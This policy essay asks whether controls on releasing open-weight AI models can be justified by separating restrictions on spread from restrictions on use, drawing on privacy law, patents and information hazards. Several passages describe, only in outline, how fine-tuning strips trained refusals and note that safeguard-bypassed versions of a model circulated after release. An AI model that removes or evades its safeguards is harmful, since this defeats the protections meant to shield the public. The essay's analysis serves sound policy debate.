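# Restricting spread or restricting use: can the distinction justify controls on releasing open-weight AI models?

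## What open-weight models are and what release changes

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. The download consists mainly of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to its input. Some developers release their weights. Others, including Anthropic and OpenAI with their strongest models, keep the weights on their own computers and sell access to the models. Open releases let universities, small firms and speakers of minority languages build on models they could never have afforded to train. They also make those models available to people who want to commit fraud or write malicious software. Governments have argued for several years about whether to restrict open releases. In the summer of 2026, officials in Washington debated a ban and decided against it, as Mozilla noted in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

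On 1 December 2026 Amazon put the weights of Ergo, a language model for programming work, on Hugging Face, the website where developers usually publish such files. Amazon (2026) said it released them because customers want to run a model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. Amazon could not have known beforehand who would download the file or why. Most would presumably be programmers with ordinary work to do. But a model that is good at finding and repairing faults in software can also help someone looking for faults to exploit, and both people download the same file. The dispute is over whether a government should be able to stop such an upload, or should allow it and act only against people who misuse the model.

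### What is in the file

A language model is a very large calculation. Text goes in as numbers, passes through many layers of simple processing units, and comes out as a prediction of the text that should follow. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a list of numbers. Ergo has 1.1 trillion of them, and according to *Amazon Ergo* (2026), by the German trade site KIberblick, the smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes,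 or a little over half a byte per number.

Fine-tuning changes a trained model's behaviour by training it further. It starts from the existing weights and needs far less data and computing than pre-training. A medical company might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of X-ray images. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a raw model helpful and have it decline harmful requests, by rewarding outputs that people approve of and penalising the others. Anyone who has the weights, not only the original developer, can keep training them towards whatever behaviour they want.

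Releasing a model's weights weakens its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Developers build some safeguards into the weights, by removing dangerous material from the training data or by training the model to refuse. They add others around the model, such as filters that check each request and answer, or staff who investigate suspicious accounts. A person who downloads the weights gets only the safeguards built into them, and further fine-tuning can undo a trained refusal.

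### From hosted access to open source

A developer has more options than publishing everything or nothing, and Bengio and colleagues arrange them in seven levels. Under hosted access, the model stays on its provider's computers and users send it requests over the internet, through an app or a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send the requests. The example in the last row comes from *Open Language Models* (2026), a lecture by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

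| Level of access | What users can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing: only the developer uses the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| App or website | Use the model through a particular application | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API to the model | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API to fine-tuning | Fine-tune the model for their own needs | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
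| Open weights | Download the model, run it on their own computers and alter it | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Study and rerun the training too, within the limits of a licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, with no restrictions on use | Pythia (EleutherAI) |

The biggest step in this table is from fine-tuning a model through an API to downloading its weights. When a customer fine-tunes GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, the resulting model stays on the provider's machines, whereas a person who downloads Llama 4 has a copy of the weights.

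Gated download, which has no row of its own, falls between the two. The developer gives the file only to people it has approved, perhaps after checking who they are and having them accept terms of use. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that regulators sort AI systems into tiers of access, and suggest gated download for some research models below the most capable class. The developer controls who gets the first copies, but after that the restriction depends on every recipient keeping the file private, because an approved copy is as complete as a public one.

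Companies and newspapers often call any downloadable model "open source", which overstates what has been released. In software, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary*, the term implies public code and a standard licence that lets people modify and redistribute the work and does not restrict particular applications. Most open-weight releases offer less. The developer withholds the training data and much of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch, and the licence often imposes conditions. Anyone may modify, redistribute or sell Ergo, for example, but an acceptable-use policy binds every user, and a company that sells hosted access to the model needs a separate contract once its total revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required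 by the official definition of open source. There are exceptions outside that sample, such as a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code of its national model.

The missing training data is a serious loss for scientists who want to know why a model behaves as it does. Running the model, or retraining it for another purpose, does not require that data, so arguments about misuse centre on the weights.

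Chinese developers release most of the leading open-weight models in late 2026, chiefly Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Zhipu (GLM). The strongest is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November. The French company Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 at the end of October, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, and Amazon's Ergo is now the strongest American open-weight model. All of them trail the best closed models by some months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimates the gap at about three months for Kimi and six for Ergo. National labels can be misleading because developers build on one another's weights. In *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports Hugging Face's finding that most of the very large open models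 released in the United States between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones.

### What a provider gives up

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, and all the provider's powers come from that. According to Toh and Jain, a host can monitor usage, limit how fast anyone uses the model, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, cut off a user, improve the safeguards and retire the model. They write that the developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy.

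Developers cannot monitor copies of a released model that people run on their own machines. A company that hosts a model can notice that one account has spent the night asking about weaknesses in a particular company's network, and can review its records afterwards. A privately run copy sends nothing back to the developer, who will usually not know that it exists.

Releasing a model's weights weakens refusal. A host can block a request, or slow or close an account. On a private copy, the only refusals left are those in the weights, which the user can alter. Users can also tamper with hosted models. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through its own fine-tuning interface, but in that case the provider could detect the attempt and revoke the result.

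Once a model's weights are released, its developer has to persuade users to install updates. If someone finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, a host can fix the fault once for all its customers. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it cannot guarantee users will adopt it. A user who is exploiting the fault has the least reason to switch.

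As for withdrawal, the developer can take down its own download page, and little else.

After release, these powers pass to whoever runs a copy of the model. Two days after Ergo's release, nine companies were selling hosted access to it, according to ModelIndex's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Each of them can monitor and block its own customers, but Amazon can monitor and block only the people who use Ergo through Amazon. A customer blocked by one host can try another.

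For users, much of the appeal of open-weight models is freedom from the provider's control. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) mentions privacy for sensitive data and the assurance of keeping the same version of a model, which a host may change without notice. Privacy matters to a hospital, for example, which may be unable to send patient records to another company. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. No provider could monitor that use in real time, so a rule requiring such monitoring would prevent it.

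### Why nobody can take a release back

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this puts a significant barrier in front of casual misusers. But these models have "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it, because removal does not reach copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere, and a determined person can still find one.

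People start altering models soon after release, which makes recall harder still. On 2 December, one day after Ergo came out, KIberblick reported that versions with the safeguards deliberately bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face, in breach of Amazon's licence. Over a longer period, developers have built more than 170,000 models on top of Alibaba's Qwen, according to Hugging Face figures in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Nearly all of these are no doubt harmless, but if Alibaba found a dangerous flaw in Qwen, removing the original would leave them all in place.

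A developer that holds a model back can still release it later, when it knows more, but it cannot take back a release. Testing therefore has to happen before release, and it has to cover modified versions as well as the original, because a clean result for the original is little guide to how modified versions will behave. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them for harmful purposes and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. Such tests can only try methods known at the time, and the weights will still be available when somebody thinks of a better method.

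### What it takes to run a large model

A person can have a model's weights and still be unable to run it. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between a model's availability and its accessibility, and the two differ widely for the largest models. To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the weights in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs). Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight they fill 405 gigabytes, and a leading chip of the time held 80. Solaiman and colleagues put the minimum at eight such chips, at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. At the original precision of two bytes per weight, the chips would cost about $300,000. Full fine-tuning needs several times as much memory, though methods that train only a small set of weights need less. Ergo needs at least four or eight current data-centre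 chips, depending on the type.

Running an open-weight model without altering it does not take much skill. Amazon's download page for Ergo gives two short commands, one to install the software and one to start the model. Keeping the model running fast and reliably takes experience, and altering it well takes more. But only one person needs the skill to alter it, since that person can upload the altered version for everyone else.

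People who lack the hardware to run a large model can pay for access to it. Hosted access to Ergo starts at $0.90 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one), though the host can then monitor their use. They can also rent chips by the hour and run their own copy, which avoids both the purchase price and the host's filters. Small models need much less hardware, and a reduced version of DeepSeek's R1 with 8 billion weights runs on a personal computer. 华尔街见闻 reports that, among Hugging Face downloads of models whose size is known, 83% have been of models with fewer than a billion weights and only 1% of models with more than 100 billion. The models that cause the most concern about misuse are in that last group, and the main obstacle to running one for a person with an ordinary laptop is the price of renting a larger machine.

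## The difference between restricting spread and restricting use

A government worried about a model like Ergo could try to keep the file away from people, or it could let them have the file and forbid certain uses of it. Lawmakers have long applied both approaches to other kinds of information.

A spread control is a rule or measure that limits who may obtain, hold or pass on information. A use control is a rule or measure that limits what people may do, or can do, with information they already have. Rules threaten a penalty, while measures create a practical obstacle. For example, a law against leaking a file and encryption of the file both limit its spread. A law against counterfeiting limits what people do with the design of a banknote, and so does the software that stops many colour copiers from copying banknotes.

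The definition of use excludes keeping information and passing it on. In ordinary English, passing information on is a way of using it, but if the definition included it, every ban on disclosure would be a use control, and controls on spread could not be distinguished from controls on use. A practical test is to imagine someone who has the information lawfully and will never share it. If a rule still limits what she may do with it, apart from keeping it, the rule is a use control.

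### Four combinations

Either control can exist without the other.

| | Use is free | Use is restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Spread is free | A published theorem | A patented invention |
| Spread is restricted | A classified file | Inside information about a company |

Patents are a clear example of restricting use without restricting spread. To get one, an inventor has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, and the patent office publishes the description. Anyone may read, teach or reprint it. But for up to twenty years from the filing date, the patent owner can stop others from making, using or selling the invention.

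Classified files are the opposite case. Secrecy law forbids an official with a security clearance to show a file to outsiders, but it does not restrict what she concludes from it or which decisions she bases on it. Other rules may stop her from making money from it. An invention can move from one category to the other without itself changing. In the United States, if officials judge that publishing a patent application would endanger national security, the patent office can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret.

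Trade secret law, like classification, mostly restricts spread. A firm that keeps a recipe secret can sue someone who steals or leaks it. It can also sue the thief for using the recipe, but that restriction on use depends on how the thief got the information. A rival that works out the same recipe independently, or by taking the product apart, may use and publish it.

Insider-trading law restricts both the use and the spread of information. Suppose a finance director learns that her company will miss its forecast. She commits no offence by knowing this, but she may not sell her shares before the news is out or tip off her brother so that he can sell his. The ban on tipping doesn't cover every disclosure. In 1983 the US Supreme Court cleared Raymond Dirks, an analyst who had told his clients about a fraud at an insurance company, because the insiders who told him were trying to expose the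 fraud, not profit from it. The ban on trading ends once the company has published the news and the market has had time to absorb it, whereas a patent restricts the use of an invention whose details are already public.

### The privacy debate

Privacy scholars have argued about a similar distinction. Much data protection law descends from guidelines that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, issued in 1980. Under these guidelines, organisations should limit the personal data they collect, state their purpose, get the person's consent where appropriate, and not use the data for something unrelated. In practice, consent came to mean clicking "I agree" under a long privacy policy. Cate, Cullen and Mayer-Schönberger (2014), in *Data Protection Principles for the 21st Century*, cite an estimate that reading the policies of just the most popular websites would take one person 244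 hours a year. They add that people think of many valuable uses for data, such as mapping flu outbreaks from search records, only after it has been collected.

They proposed to relax the rules on collection and to judge each use by its likely benefits and harms. Uses likely to do little or no harm would go ahead with basic protections. Governments would prohibit uses likely to cause significant harm, such as physical injury, and would allow the rest with protections suited to the risk. Some limits on collection would stay, including a ban on deception.

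PCAST's *Big Data and Privacy* (2014), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, reached much the same position from the technical side. It argued mainly that nobody can tell at the moment of collection which data is sensitive. A harmless-looking set of records may reveal an illness when combined with another, perhaps by a method that does not yet exist. Deleting the data later does not solve the problem, because data gets copied and the only safe assumption is that it is permanent once created. The council therefore wanted policy to concentrate on "actual uses", meaning specific events that can harm a person. Such an event usually consists of a program acting on data, and the council held that neither does the harm alone. A use also gives some evidence of intent, which a stored file does not. Landau (2015), writing in *Science*, likewise thought collection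 too beneficial to stop and turned to controlling use.

Much of this carries over to model weights. A file of weights does nothing until somebody runs it on a task, nobody can list its uses in advance, and copies of it last. The council's proposals for enforcement carry over less well. It wanted privacy rules attached to the data so that nobody could remove them, automatic logs of who had used what, and legal penalties behind both. It expected large cloud companies to build in the logging. That is plausible for banks and insurers, which can be located and audited, but a person running a private copy of a model keeps no log for anyone to inspect.

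Critics replied that some harms follow from collection itself, whatever the collector intends. Brookman and Hans (2013), in *Why Collection Matters*, list five: outsiders steal the data, employees snoop in it, the company changes its mind about how to use it, the government demands it, and people who feel watched become more careful about what they say and do. They mention an engineer who used his access to read minors' chats and call logs. They argue that a company can fully control only whether it changes its own mind, and that even a sincere promise may not survive a sale or bankruptcy. A rule limiting how the company may use the data does little to stop outsiders from stealing it.

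Another objection concerned who would decide which uses are harmful. The United States already had laws limiting the use of particular kinds of data. O'Reilly's *In the age of connected devices, will our privacy regulations be good enough?* gives the example of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which stops health insurers and employers from basing decisions on genetic data. A manager who overhears that an employee carries a gene for a disease has done nothing wrong, but may not dismiss him for it. In that law, the government decided which uses to forbid. The newer proposals, according to the same article, tended to leave that decision to industry, and the privacy scholar Chris Hoofnagle expected businesses that could make it themselves to collect all the data they could.

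Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, made the fullest case for keeping limits on collection in *Deregulating Collection* (2017). She calls the opposing view "big data exceptionalism" and remarks that it suits the business model of the dominant companies suspiciously well. Microsoft commissioned the working group behind the proposal by Cate and his co-authors, one of whom worked at the company, and the President's council included Google's Eric Schmidt and a senior adviser to Microsoft's chief executive. These ties give some grounds for her suspicion, but they don't show that the view is wrong.

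Nissenbaum's deeper objection is about power. Schneier (2016), in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*, summarises a lecture in which she drew on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that one person dominates another by being able to interfere in the other's affairs, whether or not he ever does. On this view, someone who holds a large file on you already has power over you. One reply is that domination requires arbitrary power, and that a law which reliably punished misuse would make the power less arbitrary even if the file remained. That reply depends on enforcement, and Nissenbaum doubted that regulators could enforce limits on use. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *NYU professor questions big data collection* (2016), she said they had yet to succeed in controlling what companies do with data. In the same lecture she rejected the claim that collection was unstoppable,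 since "difficult does not mean impossible" and nobody proposes to give up on fighting financial fraud. But the same reasoning applies to limits on use, so the difficulty of enforcing them is no reason to abandon them.

Europe did not follow the American council. In *Regime Change?*, Mayer-Schönberger and Padova (2016) found that the European Union's new data protection regulation tightened the rules on collection, but they found its limits on purpose and retention more mixed.

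### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum has her own account of what privacy rules should protect, which she calls contextual integrity. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) called for rules, specific to each setting, on what information websites may collect, whom they may share it with and on what conditions. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) sets out the theory in full. A flow of information respects privacy if it conforms to the legitimate norms of its setting. Describing a flow requires specifying five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. When a patient tells a doctor about a symptom in confidence, the flow conforms to the norms. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the flow violates them because the recipient and the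 terms have changed, even though the information is the same.

The theory can be used to judge new practices as well as defend old ones. Nissenbaum starts from a presumption in favour of established norms, then asks whose interests a new flow of information serves, which moral and political values it affects, and whether it promotes the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine, so confidentiality is justified by more than the individual patient's wishes. The purpose of medicine can also sometimes justify a doctor in reporting an infectious disease against those wishes.

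Controls on spread can be partial. A rule can let information go to some people, in some roles, on some terms. Gated download is an attempt to do this with model weights. Public release gives up this control, because anyone can then get the weights and a licence cannot make them keep to its terms.

Neither side of the privacy debate, however, drew quite this line between spread and use. Cate and colleagues distinguish collecting data from nearly everything done with it afterwards, including disclosing it to a third party, so a ban on passing data on would count as use regulation. Someone could therefore accept the slogan "regulate use, not collection" in their sense and still forbid a developer to upload its model's weights, since the developer already has them and uploading them is a disclosure. The slogan rules out such a ban only if "use" excludes disclosure.

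Nissenbaum's theory had the opposite gap. It is about flows of information, and none of its five elements covers what the recipient does with it. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged her to add a sixth for use, and Nissenbaum writes that she is "increasingly persuaded" she may need it. Her reason is company takeovers. If the law forbids one firm to send its customer records to another, the second firm can still get them by buying the first. A limit on how anyone may use the records would still apply after the sale.

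### Creating, possessing and telling the wrong person

Limits on creating information can look like controls on spread or use, but they apply before there is any information to spread. A government might forbid a company from training a certain kind of model, or a laboratory from running an experiment whose result would be dangerous to know. In the privacy debate, the word "collection" obscures this difference because it covers both obtaining information and creating it. A firm that buys a mailing list obtains information that already existed. Google's Street View vans created information when they recorded traffic from unencrypted home Wi-Fi networks, because they made a lasting record of something that would otherwise have vanished. For model weights, limits on creation are easy to tell apart from limits on spread, since a ban on training prevents the model from existing, while a ban on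 release leaves it with the developer.

A ban on possession is a spread control by the definition above, since it limits who may hold something, but it is much more severe than a ban on publishing. It applies even to people who received the material innocently and have shown it to nobody, and the police may have to search private computers to enforce it. PCAST, while recommending rules on use, acknowledged that societies do criminalise the mere possession of some material, child sexual abuse images being the most widely recognised example. A government could forbid developers to release a model's weights without criminalising people who had already downloaded them, so an argument for banning release does not by itself justify banning possession.

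Some laws ban passing information to someone known to intend harm. These laws restrict spread, because they forbid sharing the information. But the sharing is unlawful because of the recipient's plans, and the speaker may still publish the same facts in a textbook. A developer who uploads weights for everyone knows that a few downloaders will probably misuse them, but not which ones, so the developer's state of mind differs from that of someone helping a particular criminal.

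### Using weights without having them

Unlike the neatest examples so far, hosted access combines the two kinds of restriction. The provider restricts spread by withholding the weights, partly so that it can restrict use by supervising what its customers do. Shevlane (2022) developed the theory of this arrangement in *Structured Access*.

Shevlane observes that a model is both information and a tool. Its weights are information that people can inspect, copy and share, but they can also be run on a suitable computer to write essays or sort social media posts. A developer can therefore let people use the tool without giving them the information they would need to rebuild it. He compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Structured access limits both how people use the system and whether they can alter or reproduce it. The limits on altering and copying protect the limits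 on use, which people could otherwise undo by fine-tuning the model.

OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3, a language model it opened to approved users in 2020, show how this worked. The company generally allowed low-risk tasks, such as picking out keywords from a passage. It banned some tasks, such as writing spam, and reviewed doubtful ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Because it hosted the model, it could enforce these rules and change them as it learned more.

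Shevlane argues that releasing only the harmless parts works for facts but not for know-how. A hospital can disclose one line of a medical record and withhold the next. Instructions or software with many applications can't be divided this way, because people either know too little to use them at all or enough to use them for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot built by Microsoft researchers who worried that it would produce offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The published version couldn't produce any replies, but anyone who found replacement code online had a fully working chatbot.

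The filters and terms that a provider sets for a hosted model seem to count as use controls, because they limit what other people can do with weights the provider has. They don't fit the definition perfectly, since the customer never has the weights. But a filter on a model running on the customer's computer would be a use control, and it would be odd if moving the model to the provider's computer changed that.

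Other kinds of information sometimes allow the same separation. PCAST describes cryptographic systems that let a website use a visitor's date of birth to verify that they are over 21 without learning the date. Shevlane mentions sniffer dogs, which signal explosives in a bag without revealing its other contents. But a person usually has to learn a fact to act on it. Weights are unusual because a provider can let millions of people use them for an enormous range of tasks while keeping the file to itself.

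Conversely, a control that restricts the use of information can be meant to limit who obtains it. American courts, for example, generally refuse to admit evidence that the police found in an unlawful search. The rule restricts what prosecutors may do with evidence they already have, but its main purpose is to discourage the police from making such searches.

### A moral difference or a difference of method

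A government has options besides restricting spread and restricting use. It can limit creation, restrict the equipment or materials a misuser would need, require companies to publish information instead of withholding it, or make someone pay for harm regardless of who caused it. Laws against tools defined by their use, such as devices for picking locks, are hard to put in any of these categories. Showing that spread controls on weights are a bad idea would therefore not show that use controls are the right option, or vice versa.

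Many people nevertheless feel that restricting use is more respectable than restricting spread. One reason is that a use control falls on the person who does wrong, whereas a spread control falls on everybody who might. If a government had blocked the upload of Ergo, it would have kept the model from a programmer with a backlog of faults to fix as well as from the criminal. This is a serious drawback, but it comes from how broad the restriction is. Spread controls can be narrow, such as a gated download that turns away a handful of known fraudsters and burdens hardly anyone else. Use controls can also be broad, and a ban on using any AI model to look for software flaws would burden thousands of honest security workers.

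A second reason is respect for people as responsible adults. A law against fraud leaves me able to commit it and holds me to account if I do, while keeping a tool out of my hands treats me as a suspect. I think this is a good reason for caution, but it distinguishes punishment from prevention, and restrictions on spread and restrictions on use can each work in either way.

The insider-trading rule against tipping restricts the spread of information, but it punishes tipsters afterwards instead of stopping them in advance. Engineers have proposed building locks into DNA synthesis machines to stop them from printing dangerous sequences, which Shevlane cites as a parallel to structured access. Such a lock restricts use, but it requires no more trust in the user than refusing to sell the machine would.

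Use controls also have the moral drawback of requiring monitoring. A provider that enforces rules on use has to be able to examine what its customers ask, while a developer can withhold a file without knowing anything about the people who want it. Another drawback is that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. Shevlane accepts this but replies that open release does not really distribute that power, because each user gains the freedom to do as they like with the model but no say over what others do with it. He proposes putting developers' decisions under public regulation. Nissenbaum's worry about unused power applies both to the company that controls everyone's access and to the stranger whose private copy could help him attack someone.

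These examples suggest that restricting spread and restricting use differ mainly in method. A restriction's breadth, its timing and the surveillance it involves matter morally, but they depend only partly on whether it targets spread or use. In privacy law, *Data Is What Data Does* (Solove, 2024) takes a compatible view: protection should be proportionate to the harm and risk from collecting, using or transferring data.

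Restricting spread seems to have a moral drawback in itself that restricting use does not. People who may not obtain information cannot learn from it, check it or argue with it, whereas a patent restricts use but lets anyone read what the inventor disclosed. How heavily this counts against restricting weights depends on what a person learns by having them.

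## Whether model weights are information

People can run the Ergo file to get a model that programs well, but they would learn almost nothing from reading its 1.1 trillion numbers. Most arguments for the free flow of information were developed for books, newspapers and scientific results, which have no effect until people read them. Whether those arguments protect a file that people mostly run depends on what kind of thing the file is.

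### Data, facts and instructions

"Information" can mean any stored pattern of data, true content that a person can learn, or instructions that make a machine do something.

Engineers use "information" to mean data. In Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, the amount of information in a symbol depends only on how improbable the symbol was, not on what it means. A symbol with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a toss that was certain to land heads carries none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* points out that a "yes" that was as likely as a "no" carries one bit whether the question was about a car's headlights or a proposal of marriage, and that a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random produces a great deal of information.

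Weights are information in this sense, and the smallest official version of Ergo has room for about five trillion bits, but white noise is also information in this sense. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, trained a small network to sort photographs into ten classes and then scrambled the numbers within each of its 22 arrays. The scrambled network contained all the same numbers, but its accuracy fell from 82% to 8%, slightly worse than guessing. Counting bits does not distinguish the working network from the scrambled one, and a government deciding whether to restrict a release would care only about the working one.

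The Encyclopedia's general definition of information, in the sense of content that a person can learn, requires data that are well formed and meaningful. In *How to Account for Information*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi adds that the content must be true, arguing that false information is not information, just as a false friend is not a friend. Other philosophers also count meaningful falsehoods. Weights seem to fit neither definition well, because no individual number in the file is meaningful.

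Model weights could count as information even though people cannot read them. Scholars regarded Egyptian hieroglyphs as information before the Rosetta Stone enabled them to read any. But scribes had written the hieroglyphs in a language, so there was a meaning to recover, and nobody writes the weights of a large model in a language. Tree rings are a closer parallel because they carry information that nobody put there. The number of rings depends on the tree's age, and training likewise leaves traces of its data in the weights. Whether weights are information in this sense is doubtful, and depends on whether it is enough that people can get facts out of them by running the model.

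Instructions such as "close the window" are neither true nor false, and the Encyclopedia puts recipes, musical scores and program files in the same class. Weights largely belong there too, because they determine what a computer does with its input. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), a language model wrote weights that steered a real tractor. Weights are only part of the instructions, since a separate program specifies which calculations to perform and the weights supply the numbers. Similarly, a piano roll plays nothing without a piano. But the same program can run many different models, and the weights make one model good at finding software faults and another useless at it.

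### Reading weights without running them

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, compares the source code for a toy model with a printout of its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer could not say what the numbers mean. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that leading specialists needed months and a lot of computing power to begin explaining one medium-sized model. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, note that you can point to the 1s and 0s that make up an ordinary text file, but even the people who build a model typically don't know where it stores a given fact or exactly which facts it has kept.

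AI systems have begun to read model weights in ways that people cannot. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), researchers at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of four small game-playing networks, and it named all four games without running anything. It also repaired the controller of a simulated car that kept stalling on a ramp. It changed 3.5% of the controller's 171,664 weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 trials. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that Astra also wrote, in a single reply, a network of 20,486 weights that plays a version of the computer game Breakout. The network scored 517, while a conventionally trained network of the same design scored 25.

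These networks are tiny, and a correct answer may come more from guessing than from reading the weights. Ahmed gave a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, every weight of several image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. Claude recognised the networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known dataset of small photographs of vehicles and animals. But it gave the same answer for three networks trained on pictures of fast food and, less confidently, for the scrambled network. When Ahmed changed the order of a network's outputs, Claude still found the four that belonged together, but it named them as if they were in the usual order, so every name was wrong. Ahmed concludes that Claude did accurate arithmetic on parts of the network and filled in the meaning from its memory of well-known datasets. This doesn't refute the MIT results, which came from another model and other tasks, but Ergo is nearly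 nine million times the size of Ahmed's networks.

So weights are only partly unreadable, and they may become more readable. Their unreadability also matters less than it first appears, because weights, unlike a book, can have an effect without anyone reading them. Source code is readable, and a computer can still run it. If someone invented a perfect reader for weights, people could learn far more from Ergo, but it would still perform the same tasks for those who never looked inside.

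### Weights beside more familiar things

| | Cost of copying | Can a person read it? | Skill needed to use it | Does it do the work itself? | Range of uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Almost nothing as a file | Yes | A lot: the reader has to learn the subject | No | Wide, within its subject |
| Recipe | Almost nothing | Yes | Some | No | Usually one dish |
| Source code | Almost nothing | Yes, with training | Some | Yes, once a computer translates it | Usually one kind of task |
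| Compiled program | Almost nothing | Hardly | Little | Yes | Usually one kind of task |
| Free sample of a product | The cost of making another | There is nothing to read | Little | Yes, until it runs out | Usually one |
| Weights of a large language model | Little beyond storage | Hardly | Little to run, more to alter | Yes, for work a computer can do | Very wide |

Weights most resemble a compiled program, the form of software that computers run and people seldom read, but they have a wider range of uses. A regulator can judge a password-cracking program by its purpose, whereas a large model covers as many subjects as a shelf of textbooks, and even its developer can't list everything it might do.

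A textbook's breadth is less worrying than a model's because the reader has to do the learning. Someone who wants to break into a network using a book on computer security faces months of study, and many who might have tried it on a whim will give up. A model that can write the attack removes most of that obstacle.

A model can do a whole task only if the result is text, code or a picture, or if a computer can take the necessary steps. For a soufflé, it can provide a recipe, but a person still has to cook. Weights are therefore closer to a finished tool for someone who wants malicious software than for someone who wants a poison, who would still need ingredients and the practical skill to make it.

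A developer that uploads weights is like a firm that hands out free samples of weedkiller in the street, because both give strangers a working product without knowing what they will do with it. But the firm can end the supply by no longer handing out samples, whereas weights are not used up as a sample is, and anyone who has them can copy them for others.

A product given away for free is still a product rather than information. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products that a business supplies free of charge, for example in a sponsoring campaign. It exempts free and open-source software only when the software is developed or supplied outside commercial activity. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

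The directive also separates products from information. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product because running it can cause damage. It treats e-books, media files and "mere source code" as information rather than products. Files that drive a 3D printer or a lathe count as products, even though the directive describes their contents as "functional information". So European law already treats some information as a product when a machine acts on it directly. By that reasoning, weights belong with software and printer files. This classification determines who pays for a defect, but a government would need further reasons to forbid the product.

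### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gave the standard account of how knowledge can be dangerous. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom leaves out false information because many of the ways it does harm are obvious, such as persuading people that a dangerous drug is safe.

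Bostrom divides these hazards partly by the form the information takes. In a *data hazard*, the details are dangerous, as with the genome of a deadly germ or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. In an *idea hazard*, a general idea is dangerous even without the details. The idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs, and merely proving that such a bomb is possible encourages others to try.

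A file of weights could meet the definition, even though it states no proposition and so can't itself be true. A blueprint is a set of instructions, which can't be true either, but Bostrom presumably counts it because it conveys the truth that a device built this way would explode. One could say that Ergo's weights similarly convey the truth that a computer running them will find faults in software, which would make them a data hazard.

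On this reading, the word "true" excludes nothing, since any dangerous tool conveys the truth that it works. Bostrom also doesn't count a dictator's order to invade a country as an information hazard, because the harm comes from what the order does and not from anything the soldiers learn. Such an order resembles weights more closely than a blueprint does. When a model breaks into a network, the harm likewise comes from what the computer does, and nobody needs to have learned anything, including the person who started the model.

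His definition fits a model's answers better than the file of weights. A model can produce a huge number of true statements on request, along with some false ones, and a few of the true ones may be dangerous in the way he describes. If a user asks how to make a pathogen more infectious and gets a correct reply, that reply is an information hazard. The weights are then a source of such hazards, as an expert willing to answer the same question would be.

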